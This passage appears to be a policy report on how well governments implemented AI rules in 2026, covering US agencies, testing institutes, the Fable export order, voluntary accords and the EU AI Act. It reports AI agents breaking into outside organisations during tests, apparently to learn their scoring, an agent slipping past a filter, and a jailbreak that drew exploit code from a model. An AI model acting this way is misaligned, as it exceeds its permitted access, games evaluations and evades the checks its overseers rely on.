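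Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, because a public test of hacking ability could help attackers, but it also rules out the kind of checking Stanford did on earlier orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from developers.

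Apart from Order 14409 and the reporting duty, nearly all of this evidence concerns how the US government manages its own AI, so it supports only a limited inference about frontier development. Agencies complete tasks that are specific and that senior officials follow up, but they are unreliable at tasks that need scarce experts or depend on a disputed definition. Frontier regulation would need many such experts and would often depend on disputed definitions. However, an agency whose main job was to oversee frontier developers might take that job more seriously than a housing department takes its software inventory, and it would have a handful of companies to watch instead of hundreds of offices. The compliance rates also measure what agencies produced, and none of them shows that a model became safer.

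### A rule for private employers

New York City's Local Law 144 is a better guide to what happens when companies have to carry out an AI rule. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city have had to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its tool does.

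Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, both less than 5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rest were violating the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might be ignoring the law.

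Nearly all the impact ratios in the audits that employers did publish were above 0.8. An impact ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group, and in employment cases a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but the results are suspicious because an employer with a bad one could easily keep it private by concluding that the law didn't apply.

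The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received two complaints in two years. The city's telephone hotline had misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, which probably reduced the number of complaints, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

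A law on frontier AI could avoid some of these problems. The main developers are well known, so none of them could plausibly stay silent about whether it trains frontier models. But if the law let each developer judge which of its models are dangerous enough to need a test, developers could still use that discretion to avoid testing. The regulator would also need staff who can recognise a violation in the documents they review.

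### The public testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI (now CAISSI), test frontier models directly, so their work comes closest to showing whether governments are able to carry out policy on frontier AI.

CAISI has had less trouble getting access to models than one might expect, although all of this access is voluntary. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

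Money and staff are much scarcer. Congress kept the centre's funding at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to 2026, while AI models became more numerous and capable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funds for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that count, the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The American team is still well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress the centre needs more resources to recruit people who could easily earn more at a company.

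The centre also lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed the first, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that politics will now affect the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

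CAISI's influence on releases looks weak so far. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concluded that senior officials and presidential advisers settled the matter among themselves, and that the evaluations made little difference. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

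The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to get more done. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. The institute is also better connected inside government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its larger budget probably explains some of the difference, but instability must also have held the American centre back a good deal.

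A vulnerability in a developer's report shows that the testers found a flaw the developer could fix, but not that the developer postponed the launch or would otherwise have missed the flaw. The American centre, CAISI, has also had smaller successes. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from CAISI. Both institutes can therefore improve a product when the developer is willing to act on their findings. There is much less evidence that either has stopped or delayed a release against the developer's wishes.

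The House bill would put the American centre into law, making the centre harder for a president to dismantle, and authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He has also helped draft a broader bill that would make frontier developers hire licensed auditors and put the centre in charge of the licences. As drafted, the broader bill would not make developers follow the auditors' recommendations.

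## What happens when the White House deals directly with AI companies?

No US agency has the power to license frontier models, so in 2026 the Trump administration mostly dealt with developers directly. It either issued orders under laws that Congress had written for other purposes or asked developers for promises. Officials thus avoided most of the rule-writing and standard-setting that can weaken a policy before it reaches a company, as well as the public comment and review that can catch a bad policy.

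### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either version without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

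Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US law, as the law firm Steptoe explains, treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

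Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, which followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, officials feared that anyone might be able to use Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable, the public version. Officials may also have worried about a group linked to China, but this motive rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

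Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would halt nearly all new model releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

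Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. These accounts don't strictly conflict, because a single gap may matter a great deal in a very capable model. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, supported the administration, while a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders for no good reason.

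The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick cited. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. BIS used that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner anywhere, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require such a review.

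It was also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill before Congress would give BIS the power to regulate remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that access may leak some of the technology, since a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the same regulations exempt the compiled form of a program from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

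A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit, which left a court little time to rule. A weak legal basis may do little to restrain such an order, because a company that has lost its main product and faces criminal penalties has a strong reason to settle before a judge can rule on whether the order was legal.

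### What Anthropic gave up to get the models back

The talks were daily and intense, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July after 19 days. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had protected both national security and American leadership in AI.

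In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW's report on Lutnick's letter. The order produced promises backed by a credible threat, because Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. It would give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks. It also offered computing power and staff for joint research, and promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic acknowledges that this list combines existing work with new proposals. For example,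 the government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

Anthropic made a narrow change to the product, training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Within days of the relaunch, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that Fable refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

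Anthropic would probably have fixed the jailbreak anyway, since its safety strategy was to keep closing jailbreaks as it expected people to keep finding them. The order may have made the fix faster and stricter, but the gain in safety was small if weaker models could already do the same thing. The order's clearest effect on the pace of AI was that the public had no access to one model for 19 days.

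The order may have had more influence on the next release. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Wider release followed in July. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company complained such reviews were not sustainable. Kessler later told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Trump's June executive order. That path is officially voluntary, but developers may not see it as voluntary after watching a competitor lose its best model overnight.

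Threats of this kind give developers little guidance on what they have to do. The Fable case shows OpenAI and Google that officials may act on a jailbreak, but without a published standard, the companies can't tell how serious it has to be. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Publishing the June framework would help, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to do so in September.

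### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The administration had already clashed with Anthropic in February, when it thought the company's safeguards were too strict. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

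Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won the California case in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on the second statute.

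The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation in this sense requires bad intent, but the majority disagreed. It reasoned that the company's motives may be noble, but that it builds restrictions into Claude and could use them to stop the military from doing work the Pentagon considers necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges also found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had criticised the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the Californian judge had found the opposite.

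On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected this one to succeed because the full court had reversed panel rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other parts of the government can still buy it.

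The designation hasn't achieved what the Pentagon wanted, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two restrictions. It may still affect other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the statute as a tool the government has traditionally used against hostile or compromised suppliers, and the ruling could extend it to any American company whose restrictions hinder the government's work. In a brief to the court, 17 former national security officials warned that developers would avoid adopting safeguards the Pentagon might dislike. That effect would be hard to observe, since a company that gives up a safeguard during contract talks has no reason to announce it.

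Within four months, officials had objected that Anthropic restricted the military's use of its models too much and everyone else's too little. A national-security official could consistently hold both views. But the lesson for a developer is to keep current officials satisfied, which won't always make its models safer.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden's administration relied more on promises. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and nine more had joined a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities and developing ways to mark AI-generated content.

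*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well all 16 companies had kept these promises, scoring their public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

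A zero means that the public had no way to check a company's promise to protect its model weights. The company may still have had good security and said little about it, and some silence is sensible because details can help thieves. The commitments also don't account for all of OpenAI's 83%, because it already tested its models before release.

Companies made more demanding commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

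The deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, and by March METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with such policies. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the summit didn't prompt those two. The promise to stop is also weakened because each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can later revise the document.

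### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration turned to promises from AI companies in the autumn of 2026, after a series of security incidents at AI developers. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" but that has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Judging by the tasks the White House later gave the companies, the four layers are probably internal controls, an internal team to monitor the models, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

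The signatories and the president's advisers disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it doesn't rule out something stricter. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although both had joined the White House commitments of 2023.

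A promise without legal force can still create some legal risk. If a company told customers that an independent auditor was monitoring its models when nobody was, the Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case. The commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. This gives companies a reason to describe their controls accurately, but not to make them strong, because a company that openly admitted missing a deadline would be hard to accuse of deception.

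Trump gave the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) states that the task force used its first meeting to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The members didn't discuss new laws or rules.

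The task force's most practical project is an incident reporting system. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has to set up a way for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but did not mention any new penalty. However, officials have the export-control powers they used in June, which may make companies take the warning more seriously.

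On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories and set dates, as CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement.

| Due | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, so that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways |
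| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. Most of the tasks are specific and have a deadline, like the federal mandates that agencies implemented best. But they all call for outputs. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards, so an auditor may start work with no standards to audit against. The standards will also be the companies' own. A company that promises only to "aim" for a board review by a certain date can miss that date without breaking its promise.

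### Who caused the restraint of 2026?

Developers also restricted their own releases in 2026, often more than the government required. In April Anthropic released an early version of Mythos only to selected partners, mainly companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix vulnerabilities first. Before launching Fable, it doubled its safeguards staff and set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

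The larger pauses came after AI agents attacked real organisations. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how they were being scored. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

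In September another OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

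| 2026 | Restraint | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | Early Mythos goes only to selected partners | Anthropic |
| June | Fable 5 offline for 19 days | Commerce Department |
| June–July | GPT-5.6 goes to a small group first | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| August | Two-week training pause; largest run on hold | OpenAI |
| Summer | Riskier training environments paused for several weeks | Anthropic |
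| September | Wider pause in training and tool use | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI |

The government ordered one of these seven restraints and requested another. Both affected who could use a finished model. The government didn't order any of the pauses in training, though the directive may have slowed some work inside Anthropic because it also barred the company's foreign employees from the models for two weeks.

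Officials may still have contributed to those pauses. After June, every developer knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in a day, and pausing voluntarily might have seemed a good way to avoid that. The accord and the task force are poor explanations because both came after the pauses began. The administration was also trying to weaken another source of pressure, state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

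The companies had their own reasons to pause. A developer whose model breaks into another organisation's systems risks lawsuits and frightens customers, whatever the White House does. Investors matter too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety. The timing fits this explanation best, since most of the pauses came soon after a company discovered what its own models had done.

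Government therefore probably caused only a small part of the restraint on training in 2026, and a larger part of the restraint on releases. But developers' self-restraint may not be enough. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart its largest training run in August. None of the tasks the White House announced in December would let an auditor or an official keep such a run on hold.

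## Do binding AI laws change what developers do?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has had the power to fine developers of advanced AI models and order models off the European market. By early December it had sent companies formal questions but announced no fines or withdrawals. California and China also have binding rules. These laws have made companies disclose more, and China's have affected when products reach the public. But there is little evidence that any of them has changed how a frontier developer trains its models.

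### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to risk. Companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring, education or critical infrastructure must assess their systems and keep detailed records. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train.

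Providers of these models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

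The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, puts a model in this category if its capabilities are high enough, and presumes that they are once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (weights) in a model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just over the threshold, though training it on half as much text would keep it under.

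A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows early whether to expect the extra duties. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the Commission can designate an equally capable model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary, and has begun reviewing it.

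### The Code, the AI Office and the delays

The Act contains little detail about how developers should assess or reduce systemic risks. Independent experts supplied that detail in a Code of Practice, which was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). Developers then had 23 days before their duties began. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that don't must show it another way.

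The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation and Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. No Chinese developer is on the list. The Act still binds Meta and any Chinese company that offers models in Europe, but officials will probably need more time to judge a company that has devised its own way of complying.

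The Commission's AI Office has few people for that work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the non-profit Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, but it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

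The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, have been delayed much longer. They rely on technical standards for how companies should comply, and Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay tied to the readiness of those standards. The resulting amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, moved the start of the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one area. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

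Lawfare notes that the delay didn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but the Act's ambition for these models had already narrowed in other ways. Developers had a year in which the duties applied but the Commission couldn't enforce them. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness. The AI Office has also chosen informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

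### What the Commission had enforced by December 2026

If those dialogues fail, the Commission can demand information, get access to a model and test it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and finally restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

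The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues.

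In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests for information, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many security incidents there had been over the summer, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

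A case against either company would be legally difficult because the Act exempts some research, and the models broke into other organisations during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption does cover them, the Act is weakest inside companies before release, where the most alarming behaviour of 2026 took place.

Enforcement also carries political risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump threatened the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Soares also quotes Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had used only the mildest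 of its formal powers.

The European Commission has moved faster under older legislation than under the AI Act. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That law, which covers online platforms, already gave officials a way to act on a publicly visible harm.

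### What companies did differently in Europe

The best evidence that the AI Act changed frontier developers' behaviour is their incident reporting. At the end of July 2026, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' attacks before the public knew of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies also published accounts, so the public would probably have learned of the attacks anyway. But without the Act, OpenAI would have had little reason to brief the Commission privately about a break-in at an American company. Regulators probably learned of the attacks earlier because of the Act, although it didn't prevent them.

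The EU AI Act's effect on safety frameworks is harder to see. The twelve companies that had frameworks by March 2025 published them months before the Act's duties began. Some may have been preparing for the Act, since the EU had already adopted it. For the rest, the Act mainly makes it harder to drop frameworks they adopted voluntarily.

Training-data summaries are a clearer test of the Act's effect, because developers often disclosed little about their data before. Companies that now publish a summary probably do so because of the Act. Yet more than 30 companies had published none a year after the duty began. Some of them may sell only older models, for which summaries aren't due until 2027, but this duty is one of the Act's easiest to meet and check.

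Companies can also respond to a law by withholding products from the region it covers. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. This is weak evidence about the AI Act, because Meta's immediate dispute was over privacy law and the use of Facebook and Instagram posts for training, and the Act's duties for such models were still a year away. But it illustrates a limit on any regional law, since Meta still trained the models and released them elsewhere.

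### State laws in the United States

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the EU's law. It would have required developers to be able to shut down covered models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He then asked three experts to advise the state. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

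California's next law, SB 53, largely follows that advice. New York's RAISE Act was first closer to SB 1047, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | In force from | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations |
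| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report an incident | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

All three laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. SB 53 and New York's amended law reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, whereas a fine at the EU's 3% rate would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

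SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may fall outside both.

Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and said the law formalised practices it already followed. By Anthropic's account, the law changed little there at first. It could matter more if a developer later wants to weaken its framework. The developer may still do so, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so it can't drop a safeguard quietly.

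Other proposals rely more on outside checks. SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get a legal defence if someone sued them over an injury. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Bommasani and colleagues note that Illinois and New York lawmakers were then considering yearly third-party audits for frontier developers.

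### Washington's attempts to override the states

Many in the industry would prefer one national law. Congress can pre-empt state laws, meaning replace them with a federal one. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned at a panel that states could adopt conflicting definitions and that small firms would find compliance hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

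Congress twice declined to pass a measure against state AI laws in 2025. The Senate voted 99–1 to strip one from a budget bill, and in December Republican leaders gave up on putting one in the annual defence bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which set up the Justice Department task force against state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws were "onerous". But the executive branch can't pre-empt a state law on its own, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out. It has to win in court or persuade Congress. The task force started work in January 2026, but several other parts of the order stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of state laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July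 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation would override conflicting state laws.

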